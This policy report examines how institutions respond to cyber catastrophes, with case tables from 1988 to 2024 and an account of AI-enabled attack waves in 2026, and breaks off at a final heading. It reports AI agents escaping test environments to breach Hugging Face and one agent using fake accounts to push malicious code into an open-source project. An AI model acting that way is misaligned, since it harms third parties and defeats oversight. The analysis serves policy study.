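# What Institutions Follow a Major Cyber Catastrophe, and How to Prepare Them for AI-Enabled Attacks

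## What counts as an AI-enabled cyber catastrophe

A cyber catastrophe is a cyber incident whose damage spreads far beyond its first victims and strains a country's ability to respond. An early example was the Morris worm, a graduate student's experimental program that got out of control in November 1988 and slowed or stopped thousands of the computers then on the internet. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017, halted container terminals and drug factories on several continents. Political scientists call a sudden shock that pushes a problem up the political agenda a focusing event. Governments and companies tend to respond to such shocks by creating new security bodies and rules, some of which have made computer users safer, while others changed little or did not last.

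In an AI-enabled attack, people use AI to do a substantial part of the work, such as finding flaws or running the intrusion. They usually use an AI agent, a program in which a model works through a task in many steps using software tools. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude agents to attack about thirty organisations at once, and the agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A little over a year later, cyber agencies in at least six countries were warning about AI-driven attacks. It is harder to say whether any of these attacks amounts to a catastrophe, because that depends on how one measures the damage and how much of it comes from the AI.

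### Flaws, worms and the bodies that deal with them

Most intrusions begin with a weakness, often a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the program's makers never intended, such as reading other people's files or running commands on someone else's server. A software update that closes the flaw is called a patch. Patches take time, as Lake (2026) pointed out in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, because the maker has to test the update and then everyone who runs the program has to install it. A flaw that attackers find and use before a patch exists is called a zero-day. Many break-ins require no software flaw, only a stolen password or a machine left open to the internet.

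A break-in needs a way to spread to become a mass event. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without its author's help, so the number of victims grows until defenders patch or disconnect the remaining machines. A supply-chain attack reaches many victims through a product or supplier they all trust. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid code in a routine update to network-management software, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it. NotPetya used both methods, entering companies through an update to a Ukrainian tax program and then spreading through their networks as a worm.

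An incident response team is a standing group that receives reports of attacks, warns others and helps contain the damage. Governments run national teams, and private firms sell similar help. Both have a fixed number of trained people, so a large emergency tests a country's surge capacity, meaning the responders, money and tools it can add quickly when many victims need help at once. A regulator writes binding rules and penalises organisations that break them. For instance, the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose serious cyber incidents to investors. Regulators have little to do with the emergency itself. A review board investigates an incident afterwards to find causes and recommend changes, without assigning legal fault. The US Cyber Safety Review Board has had no members since January 2025, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber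 Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026).

One agency can do more than one of these jobs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps victims of attacks and can order civilian federal agencies to install a particular patch by a set date.

### Attackers who use AI, and agents that act without orders

In October 2026 a China-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days. Its main tool was Artex, according to *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026). Artex is software for penetration testing, which means breaking into a network with the owner's permission to find its weak points. The operator describes a goal in ordinary words, and the software turns it into commands that AI agents carry out with little further human involvement. Vapor Panda used Artex on government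 agencies and telecommunications providers without their permission. This was an AI-enabled attack because people set the goal and wanted the result.

In an unauthorised agent action, an AI agent enters or changes a computer system that nobody told it to touch. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing the hacking skills of an agent running on Claude Mythos 5. The agent could not solve its exercise within the rules. It tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project, then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainers to accept it. They refused, and the Institute said the episode did no real-world harm, according to Lake. This was a near miss, an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the maintainers had accepted the code, it could have reached everyone who installed the project's next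 version, which is how a supply-chain attack works.

The difference affects how institutions can respond. After Vapor Panda's campaign, investigators had to find out who carried out the attack, and no Western authority could order the group to stop. The Institute, by contrast, knew whose agent had misbehaved and could announce that it would run such tests without internet access until it had stronger controls. Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant whom Lake interviewed, wants the owners of an agent that hacks to face criminal charges, which requires an owner within reach of a court.

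Some AI systems are also easier to switch off than others. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), a survey of sceptical experts, includes a September 2026 argument by Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, that Anthropic's most capable models could not copy themselves and escape, because the machines they need exist only in data centres. Tait's argument covers the escape of a company's own model. It does not cover an attacker who rents machines to run an open-weight model, which its maker cannot switch off because anyone can download and run the files. Vapor Panda paired Artex with AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models as open-weight.

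### Measuring the damage

In February 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) described a catastrophic AI attack as one that could shut down hospitals, black out cities and disrupt core government systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and use it to take over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" and argued that Amodei had not explained how the break-ins would work, how the botnet would survive, or how it would escape law enforcement, as Johnson recounts.

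Martin also chairs the technical committee of the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British non-profit that has made the most systematic attempt to grade real incidents. Since 2025 it has rated major events from category 1, the mildest, to category 5, the most severe, based on their cost in the UK and the number of UK organisations affected. Such a scale is useful to insurers because a policy that excludes or covers "systemic" events needs an outside party to decide which events are systemic.

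At the end of August 2025, intruders forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to shut down its computer systems, and its British factories stood still for about five weeks. The Centre placed the event in category 3, with an estimated loss of £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 UK organisations. Most of the loss came from halted production at the company and its suppliers. Nearly all of the affected organisations were suppliers, few of which had suffered an intrusion themselves. The Centre had placed the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op earlier that year in category 2, with an estimated loss of £270 million to £440 million.

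Category 3 is the middle of the range, yet this event led the British government to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan. That suggests Britain has not yet experienced a category 5 event.

The attacks that cause the largest financial losses are not always those that affect the most organisations. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 was worth more than $6 billion, well over twice the Jaguar Land Rover loss, but it initially affected a single company. Vapor Panda's campaign affected 200 organisations but caused most of them little visible loss. An attack can also disrupt a vital service while causing little financial loss, as ruining a blood supply would. Sabin writes that at the start of November hackers tampered with refrigeration systems at dozens of European grocery stores in one night, spoiling the food, and that the attacks also affected French blood banks.

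The interruption of essential services is a better guide than financial loss to whether a country is coping, because a wealthy company can absorb a large loss but a hospital cannot postpone its emergencies. It is also the hardest measure to quantify, which may be why the Centre's scale leaves it out. This report therefore defines a cyber catastrophe with separate tests for whether damage spread far beyond the first victims and whether it strained the country's ability to respond.

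### The wave of autumn 2026

Security specialists were calling October 2026 "Black October" before the month was over. On 21 October several European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites. The Binance theft followed eight days later. Reports of intrusions into government networks continued to emerge through November. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) lists recent disclosures by the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA, the FBI, the federal courts and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Dozens of other countries reported AI-assisted attacks on government systems and banks, and on 30 November Canada and Ghana each reported an incident.

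On the same day, CISA published an alert about what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, a class of tools that includes Artex. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says the agency had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at operators of critical infrastructure. It names Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were among the victims. Britain and Canada issued similar alerts, and *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany did too.

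CISA's central finding was that the frameworks increase the speed of attacks, the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes attackers try, but don't change the attackers' methods or the weaknesses they target. Canadian officials reported that in some of their cases, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. Google's researchers saw one China-linked group get deep into a network in as little as 15 minutes.

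Amazon said in November that Chinese hackers breaking into universities in Asia had apparently used Cairn to discover a zero-day, which seems to conflict with CISA's account. If Amazon is right, at least one framework can find new vulnerabilities as well as exploit known ones faster, and organisations that have installed every available patch are still exposed.

*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, most of which reported dramatic increases in October. Guy Segal, chief executive of the Israeli firm Sygnia, said the company rejected as many victims on 29 October alone as it had between January and June. One American company that called that day gave in to a ransomware gang, which locks or steals data and demands payment. The gang had a backlog too,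 and replied that it was "too busy currently" and asked the company to "wait patiently."

### The November outages

At least eight American systems failed between 12 and 17 November, according to The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026). The failures looked like an attack to many people because they came so soon after October. Officials and executives denied it each time, but the administration was still trying to calm the public on 18 November, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

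The known causes are ordinary. Microsoft 365, Microsoft's email and office service, went down partly because of a software bug that had gone unnoticed since July. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide on 13 November after a flood of network traffic destabilised ageing equipment. EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026) reports that seventeen air-traffic centres lost service or slowed down and that airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights. A contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router at one of the two sites the FAA has linked to the trouble. A software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at several large banks. The National Security Agency's classified internal network also went offline, and the agency issued only a brief statement.

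The White House blamed separate failures in patching and upgrades. Adam Segal, who directs cyber policy research at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, explained this more fully in the Council's podcast interview *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026). He separated the month's hacks from its outages. AI is uncovering flaws faster, he said, so companies and governments are rushing to patch them, and rushed patches break things. He put the Microsoft failure in this category and thought the FAA's was "some type of update as well".

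On this account, AI contributed to the outages through the defenders' actions. The theory fits the timing, and Nicole Perlroth, a former *New York Times* cybersecurity reporter, wrote that what she was hearing was consistent with it. It fits the individual cases less well. Microsoft's bug dates from July, before the October rush, so the rush can explain that failure only if a later change triggered the bug. The overloaded network of old equipment might have failed in any month. Nobody independent has checked the theory. Microsoft wrote its own post-mortem, and the FAA is investigating together with the contractor whose router is in question.

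### How much of it was AI

The firms in the Reuters survey agree that they were busy but differ on how much busier than usual, partly because they counted different things.

| Firm | October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers up fivefold | Not given |
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | 2026 average |
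| Kroll | Incidents up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents up 60% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases up by about two-thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41%, severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
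| Huntress | Incidents flat | October 2025 |

The largest figure in the table counts calls for help, and Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, likewise reported a threefold rise in requests for investigation. Calls exaggerate a surge once firms start refusing work, because a victim that Sygnia turns away calls another firm and appears in both firms' figures. Alarm about the PHP flaws must also have led some organisations to request checks they would not otherwise have sought. Counts of confirmed incidents are more reliable, and most of those rose by between a quarter and three quarters, which still makes for a very bad month.

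Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Rapid7's extra cases were lower-level intrusions, which Beek described as part of "a year-long climb in volume". This is roughly what one would expect if the new tools mainly help weaker attackers attempt more intrusions, and the FBI has warned that Artex lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once. Sophos spent longer hours on the same number of cases, which is harder to interpret but could mean that each intrusion had spread further by the time the responders arrived.

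None of these figures separates attacks with AI from attacks without it. Victims find it hard to tell the two apart because, according to CISA, the methods are the same and the main sign of automation is a burst of activity too fast for a person. The best evidence of AI's role therefore comes from individual investigations, such as CrowdStrike's study of Vapor Panda, but there are few of these compared with the number of breaches in the news. Sabin found no clear evidence of AI in the refrigeration attacks, for which some experts suspect Russia and others Iran.

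The Binance theft, the largest loss of the autumn, is the most disputed case. Accounts of Black October regularly list it alongside breaches attributed to AI tools. But the specific finding, from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, is that the thieves, whom investigators identify as North Korean, probably used automation to move the coins and cover their tracks after the theft. That automation need not have involved AI, and it does not show how the thieves got in. The theft is a poor example of an AI-enabled attack until someone publishes evidence about the break-in itself.

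There is also no sign that a single campaign is behind the wave. The suspects include Chinese espionage groups, North Korean thieves, ransomware gangs and possibly Iranian or Russian saboteurs, who have different aims. Adam Segal noted that the attackers in the government breaches seemed to want data and did not so far appear to be trying to take down critical infrastructure.

The wave only partly meets the definition of a cyber catastrophe. It strained the ability to respond, and incident response firms turned victims away. But no single AI-enabled attack on record from that autumn spread its damage far beyond its first victims, as NotPetya did. The harm came from many ordinary break-ins at about the same time. A country can run out of responders this way without suffering the single large attack that its emergency plans describe.

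## Predicting whether an incident will produce new institutions, and which

The damage an incident does is a poor predictor of what institutions governments create afterwards. The Morris worm destroyed no files, yet the US Defense Department's research agency was paying for a permanent response team within weeks. In February 2024 a ransomware gang broke into Change Healthcare, a company that processes a large share of American medical claims. Pharmacies and hospitals went unpaid for weeks and the gang took records on about 190 million people, but no new institution followed. Political scientists who study disasters have worked on this kind of question since the 1980s. Their theory is too loose to forecast a particular law, but it narrows down what to check in the first weeks, chiefly who can act on their own authority and which proposals are already written.

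### The conditions for a focusing event

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 and used it loosely to cover disasters, symbols that suddenly caught on, and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland of North Carolina State University tightened the definition in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, quotes the 1997 wording. Cyber incidents meet some of Birkland's conditions more easily than others.

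The event has to be sudden. A plane crash comes without warning, and a hurricane with a few days' notice. An intrusion is sudden only for people who first hear of it when it is disclosed. Russian officers had been inside the networks of SolarWinds customers for about nine months before anyone noticed. Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, also note that a major cyber incident is hard to tell from a routine one in its early stages. The event also has to be relatively rare, which rules out ordinary data breaches.

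The incident has to do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, so a near miss can qualify. The harm has to fall on a definable area or "community of interest", which for a software flaw might be everyone who runs the product. Policymakers and the public also have to learn of it at virtually the same time. Many cyber incidents don't meet this last condition, because the victim, its hired investigators and often an agency or two know for weeks before the news breaks, and have time to settle on an explanation.

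Birkland calls an event that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event, because many such events change nothing. DeLeo and colleagues list factors that make some stronger than others, including severity, how people frame the problem, and existing agencies and laws. They also list claims that nobody could have foreseen the event, which let the responsible officials blame chance and so make them more willing to discuss what to do next.

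### Why a proposal has to be waiting

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes Kingdon's theory that a policy window opens only when the separate streams of problems, policies and politics meet, and that most windows close before anyone uses them. Events draw attention to a problem. Specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups work on proposals, often for years and often with a different problem in mind. Politics depends on the national mood and on who holds office.

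Developing a proposal from scratch takes much longer than attention to an incident lasts. Drafters circulate a proposal and trim it in response to colleagues' objections until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to the public, and has some chance with elected officials. Kingdon called this process softening. The people he called policy entrepreneurs therefore keep finished proposals ready and wait for an event to attach them to. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes lobbyists, who do this in public, from analysts and academics, who do it out of sight. Kingdon also observed that officials may not keep attending to a problem unless they know that a solution exists.

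The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, after Congress had been deadlocked for years over how to regulate spills. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990 under pressure from the spill, and most of the Act's text came from the earlier debate.

### Attention that fades without learning

Birkland's early work assumed that an event shows people what went wrong and so leads them to the right remedy. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) retracts much of this, calling the earlier theory mechanistic and arguing that an event at first widens the range of remedies under discussion. The hijackers of September 2001 carried small weapons past airport checkpoints and got through weak cockpit doors. Congress dealt with both problems, but it also took up nearly everything else on the aviation-security agenda. The Patriot Act, which eased terrorism prosecutions,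 consisted largely of measures its supporters had wanted for years, and it became law before anyone had investigated the attacks.

A legislature's response also depends on what it has the power to do. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parents and thin school budgets. Congress passed harsher penalties and funding for school security, which were among the few things it could realistically do. Congress is similarly limited in cyber policy, where it cannot patch software itself and tends to fund offices or require reports.

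In a summary for The Society Pages, a social science website, Birkland sorts official responses to disasters into five patterns. In one, policy changes at once with no inquiry. In another, the inquiry is a cover for officials. In a third, the inquiry is sound but the changes come from elsewhere, as when the US government launched the Department of Homeland Security two days before it set up the commission on the September 11 attacks. In a fourth, a careful inquiry leads to no change because of cost or opposition. Only the last pattern has a thorough inquiry that leads to changes based on its findings, as happened at NASA after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Birkland calls the reports from the hasty or evasive cases "fantasy learning documents".

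A new law is therefore weak evidence that anyone learned from the disaster. DeLeo and colleagues note that many post-disaster laws only increase funding for existing programmes.

Disasters may also be losing their power to hold attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Public interest fell significantly during the pandemic and remained lower afterwards. The sample is small, and people search more for storms that hit big cities, but Birkland also suggested in 2019 that events may stop focusing attention once they become frequent. If the same is true of cyber breaches, another breach may be less likely to move a legislature.

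### Crises that build slowly

The classic cases are over in hours or days. When DeLeo and colleagues checked COVID-19 against the 1997 definition, it failed most of the conditions. It was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden, had no particular location, and was known to American officials before the public. It nevertheless dominated the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* more than any other disease outbreak since 1995. Congress passed eleven related laws between March and August 2020. They funded relief, testing and loans, but none was designed to prevent the next pandemic.

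The paper sorts crises by how fast the signs of trouble accumulate and how long the effects last. A fast, short crisis is the familiar focusing event, which gets a great deal of attention and tends to produce small adjustments. A slow, short crisis, such as a minor Ebola outbreak abroad, gets little attention in Washington. If the signs accumulate slowly over years, as they did with avian influenza, officials have time to prepare. A fast, long crisis such as COVID-19 can open several windows for policy change in succession, although relief spending dominates the early ones. The paper also cites flood research suggesting that a single event seldom opens a window but that experience of several does.

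Lithuania's record fits the accumulating version well. Ramūnas Vilpišauskas of Vilnius University (2024) found that cyberattacks attributed to Russia kept increasing there, yet the country took a decade to put adequate laws and bodies in place. Policymakers did not understand the subject, and responsibility was scattered across institutions. Russia's aggression against Ukraine in 2014 turned cybersecurity into a matter of national defence, and parliamentary elections then created an opportunity for large changes in 2017 and 2018. The full-scale invasion of 2022 was a far bigger shock but changed only operational matters, perhaps because the main institutions already existed.

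### Awarding the label afterwards

It is easy to call an event "focusing" once policy has changed. If the word means only that, no case could count against the theory, and it could not be used for prediction. Birkland concedes much of this. He calls his theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains past cases but cannot be used to predict how much an event will matter. His own studies looked for effects within two years. He also admits that scholars like to study fields prone to disaster, and so may be choosing their cases by the outcome.

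Even a well-known case can mislead. Political support for the nuclear industry in the United States had collapsed by 1974, according to Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two other political scientists whom Birkland cites. That was five years before the accident at the Three Mile Island power station, which many people believe ended the building of nuclear plants in the country.

A similar mistake is possible in cyber policy. In December 2020 Congress passed a defence bill that created the post of National Cyber Director in the White House. Valeriano, a scholar of cyber conflict, called it "the most significant cyber security legislation to date". The Senate passed the bill on 11 December, two days before the public learned of the SolarWinds attack, and most of the important cyber provisions came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel of legislators and experts that had reported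 in March. But the bill became law only on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode a presidential veto, so it looks like a response to the attack if one goes only by the dates.

A fairer test is to predict an event's effect on institutions from its features in the first days, before anyone knows what the response will be, and then check what has changed after two years. The test has to include events whose features predicted change but that changed nothing, and it has to check whether any change was already under way before the event.

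### A quarter-century of "cyber Pearl Harbor"

American officials have long tried to produce the effect of a focusing event by warning of one. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traces that phrase from its first appearance in 1991 until just before Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. Its meaning hardly changed from a surprise attack on power, transport or other vital systems, with catastrophic physical results. Most of the warnings came from government officials, who were often vague about who would attack and offered little evidence, but news media repeated their claims uncritically. In the best-known example, Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, said in an October 2012 speech that hackers could dismantle the country's power grid, transport, financial networks and government, according to *Cyberattack threat at Pearl Harbor scale* (Physics Today, 2012).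 Panetta was still giving the warning in 2019.

The 2016 attack consisted of stolen email and online propaganda. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), Lawson and Middleton argue that years of imagining a spectacular attack had made this one harder to recognise. They quote James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said the country had built "a cyber Maginot Line that our opponents easily move around."

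It is hard to establish how far the metaphor is to blame, since there is no United States without it to compare. The danger to infrastructure was also real, as the study accepts, and in 2021 a ransomware attack cut off fuel to the East Coast. The study is more persuasive on a narrower point. A warning has no date or victims, so it cannot open a policy window the way an event does, but it can teach people what a serious attack looks like. An incident that looks different then gets less attention than its harm deserves. By November 2026 the phrase had returned as "AI Pearl Harbor", and Dario Amodei's prediction of a botnet seizing the whole internet follows the same pattern as Panetta's speech.

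### Six questions for the first weeks

The theory can be turned into questions that someone could answer soon after an incident, mostly from public information. The questions should also cover advocacy groups and media attention, which Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* adds to the conditions for change.

- **Is there one event with a date and identifiable victims?** A run of smaller incidents can add up to the same thing, but it takes longer.
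- **Did the public learn of it when officials did?** Officials who knew first can choose the moment and the explanation.
- **Whose systems failed?** Ministers and generals can reorganise their own networks more easily than a private company's.
- **Who can act without a new law?** This might be a president, a regulator with unused powers, or an agency with money for a contract.
- **Which proposals exist in draft, and who is promoting them?** The answer usually describes the new institution better than the incident does.
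- **Is a change of government or a must-pass bill close?** Either can carry a proposal that would fail alone.

### Eleven incidents, 1988 to 2024

| Incident | Harm | What followed | Time taken | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | Thousands of computers slow or unusable | Response team at Carnegie Mellon University, with Defense Department money | Weeks | Yes |
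| Code Red, July 2001 | Worm on about 359,000 servers within a day | Security programme inside Microsoft | Six months | Microsoft dissolved the separate unit in 2014 and kept the methods |
| Estonia, April–May 2007 | Government, bank and news sites offline at intervals for three weeks | NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn | One year | Yes |
| Agent.btz, autumn 2008 | Spyware on classified US military networks | US Cyber Command | Eight months to the order | Yes, and larger |
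| Office of Personnel Management, June 2015 | Theft of background files on about 21.5 million people | Information-sharing law; new background-check bureau | Six months; seven months | Law has an expiry date and lapsed for weeks in 2025; Defense Department absorbed the bureau in 2019 |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion in losses worldwide | No major new body; allied governments jointly blamed Russia | Eight months | Governments have repeated the practice |
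| Equifax, September 2017 | Theft of records on about 147 million people | No new body; free credit freezes; a legal settlement | Eight months; 22 months | Freezes, yes |
| SolarWinds, December 2020 | Spies in nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | Executive order on software security; Cyber Safety Review Board | Five months; 14 months | Board without members since January 2025 |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Main fuel pipeline to the East Coast shut for five days | Emergency pipeline rules; incident-reporting law | Three weeks; ten months | Law, yes; the regulator has repeatedly renewed the rules |
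| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Medical payments halted for weeks; theft of about 190 million records | No new body; proposed changes to health-data rules | Ten months | No body to survive |
| Salt Typhoon, autumn 2024 | Chinese spies in at least nine US telecoms companies | Ruling that carriers must secure their networks | Under four months | Regulator withdrew it in November 2025 |

These incidents are well known, so the selection leans towards those that drew a response. Most are also American. With only eleven cases, a pattern is little more than a reason to look more closely at the next incident.

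In late April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and Russian speakers rioted. For about three weeks, floods of junk traffic knocked Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers offline. Many of the attackers were plainly Russian sympathisers, but whether the Russian state was responsible remained uncertain. In May 2008 seven countries agreed to found the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn. Estonia had proposed such a centre in 2004, so the attack brought sponsors to an existing plan.

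In 2017, intruders broke into Equifax, one of the three main American credit bureaus, which had failed to install a patch released two months earlier. They took names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. The chief executive left within three weeks of the disclosure, and congressional committees held angry hearings. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner proposed a cybersecurity office at the Federal Trade Commission with the power to impose automatic fines, but their bill did not pass. Congress made credit freezes free in a 2018 law whose main purpose was to loosen the rules on banks. Equifax settled with federal and state authorities in 2019 for at least $575 million.

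In autumn 2024, newspapers reported that a Chinese espionage group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies. The group had reached call records, the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, and the phones of people in both presidential campaigns. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, ruled that an existing wiretap law required carriers to secure their networks. A new administration took office days later. It dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had begun to examine the case, and in November the Commission revoked its ruling.

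Whether an official can act alone predicts new institutions better than Birkland's conditions, which do not separate the incidents that led to them from those that did not. The Change Healthcare attack was sudden, enormous and visible in any American pharmacy, but it changed almost nothing. SolarWinds did no damage that an ordinary citizen could see, yet it led to an executive order and a review board. It came to light five weeks before a new president took office who had no attachment to the old arrangements. After Colonial Pipeline, the Transportation Security Administration took three weeks to impose cybersecurity duties on pipelines, using a power it already had but had never used for that purpose. After Equifax, no single official had comparable freedom to act. The health department did after Change Healthcare, but it published its proposal at the end of December 2024, about three weeks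 before the administration changed.

New institutions also followed more often when the systems that failed were the government's. The Morris worm, Estonia, Agent.btz, the Office of Personnel Management and SolarWinds incidents all struck networks that governments ran or depended on directly, and each led to a new body. The other six incidents struck mainly private systems, and the only public body they produced was a ransomware task force of existing agencies, which Congress required in the reporting law after Colonial Pipeline. This is probably because officials can reorganise their own agencies by order, whereas imposing a body on an industry requires a law and attracts lobbying. Officials may also take an intrusion more seriously when the stolen files are theirs.

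### Four regularities and their exceptions

*Bodies that need no new law come first.* After the Morris worm, an agency paid for a team, and after Agent.btz, the defence secretary signed an order. After Colonial Pipeline, emergency rules preceded the reporting law by nine months. The clear exception is the theft from the Office of Personnel Management. Congress passed an information-sharing law in December 2015, a month before the White House announced its new bureau. Legislators had been arguing over versions of that law since 2011, and congressional leaders attached it to a spending bill that had to pass.

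An official can create an institution quickly by order, but another official can undo it the same way. The review board and the telecoms ruling both ended this way within a year of a change of president. Yet the 1988 response team has lasted 38 years on government contracts, and Cyber Command ran for several years before Congress wrote it into law. A body with no law behind it is vulnerable, but it can survive if it has loyal users or a powerful parent organization.

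*New institutions usually come from proposals drafted before the incident.* The Tallinn centre and the information-sharing law both did, and Cyber Command merged two units that the military already had. The clearest exception is the response team created after the Morris worm, which grew out of a meeting held days after the outbreak, without a finished design. It was cheap and needed few people's consent, which may be why nobody had to water it down first. Bills for a national data-breach law had been circulating for more than a decade before the Equifax breach, but having a draft ready did not help when the majority in Congress wanted fewer rules.

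*Voluntary coordination comes before duties.* A voluntary response team in 1988 and voluntary information-sharing in 2015 were followed by compulsory pipeline rules in 2021 and a reporting law in 2022. Pipeline companies had worked under voluntary federal guidelines for ten years before the 2021 emergency rules. After Salt Typhoon, the order was reversed. The duty came first, and the Commission later withdrew it, citing promises the carriers had made voluntarily.

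*New bodies are attached to existing agencies.* The response team went to an established university institute, Cyber Command to Strategic Command and the review board to the Department of Homeland Security. The White House put the background-check bureau inside the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that had lost the files. The exception is Tallinn's centre, an international organisation with its own sponsors that is accredited by NATO but sits outside its chain of command. The choice of parent is often a designer's main decision, because the parent's budget and political standing come with it.

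### OpenAI's July disclosure

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that somebody had broken into its systems, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were two of its own models, whose hacking ability it had been testing with the usual safeguards turned down. The models escaped from their closed test environment, reached the internet, and combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's live systems. On 20 July OpenAI had described a separate case in which a pre-release model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

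On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model. The bill set thresholds for revenue and computing costs, a list of emergency triggers and a scale of daily fines, as described in Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026). Most of the text probably existed before the disclosure, because two days is very little time to write a bill that detailed and agree on it across parties. The idea was certainly older, since California's legislature had passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, which the governor vetoed.

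The July disclosure is close to a textbook focusing event. It was sudden and had a date, a named culprit and a named victim. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind", and legislators learned of OpenAI's part in it when everyone else did. Its weak point is that it did little harm, so it mattered for what it suggested about the next incident. Birkland's definition covers such events, although most near misses are forgotten.

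The effects on Congress are harder to read. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions. But the most promising bill of the late summer, under negotiation between Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, was mainly a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, according to people close to the talks who spoke to the news site Semafor. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. LaCasse (2026) relays their account in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A resignation is not a harmful event in Birkland's sense, so anyone watching only for disasters would have missed it. It is much closer to Kingdon's symbol that catches on, which Birkland has proposed dropping from the definition of a focusing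 event.

LaCasse also describes two AI safety laws that California's governor signed in early September. One requires the state to designate, by January 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new models. The other sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Both bills date from early 2025, well before the break-in involving OpenAI's models, so the break-in at most eased their passage.

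### The autumn wave and the new Congress

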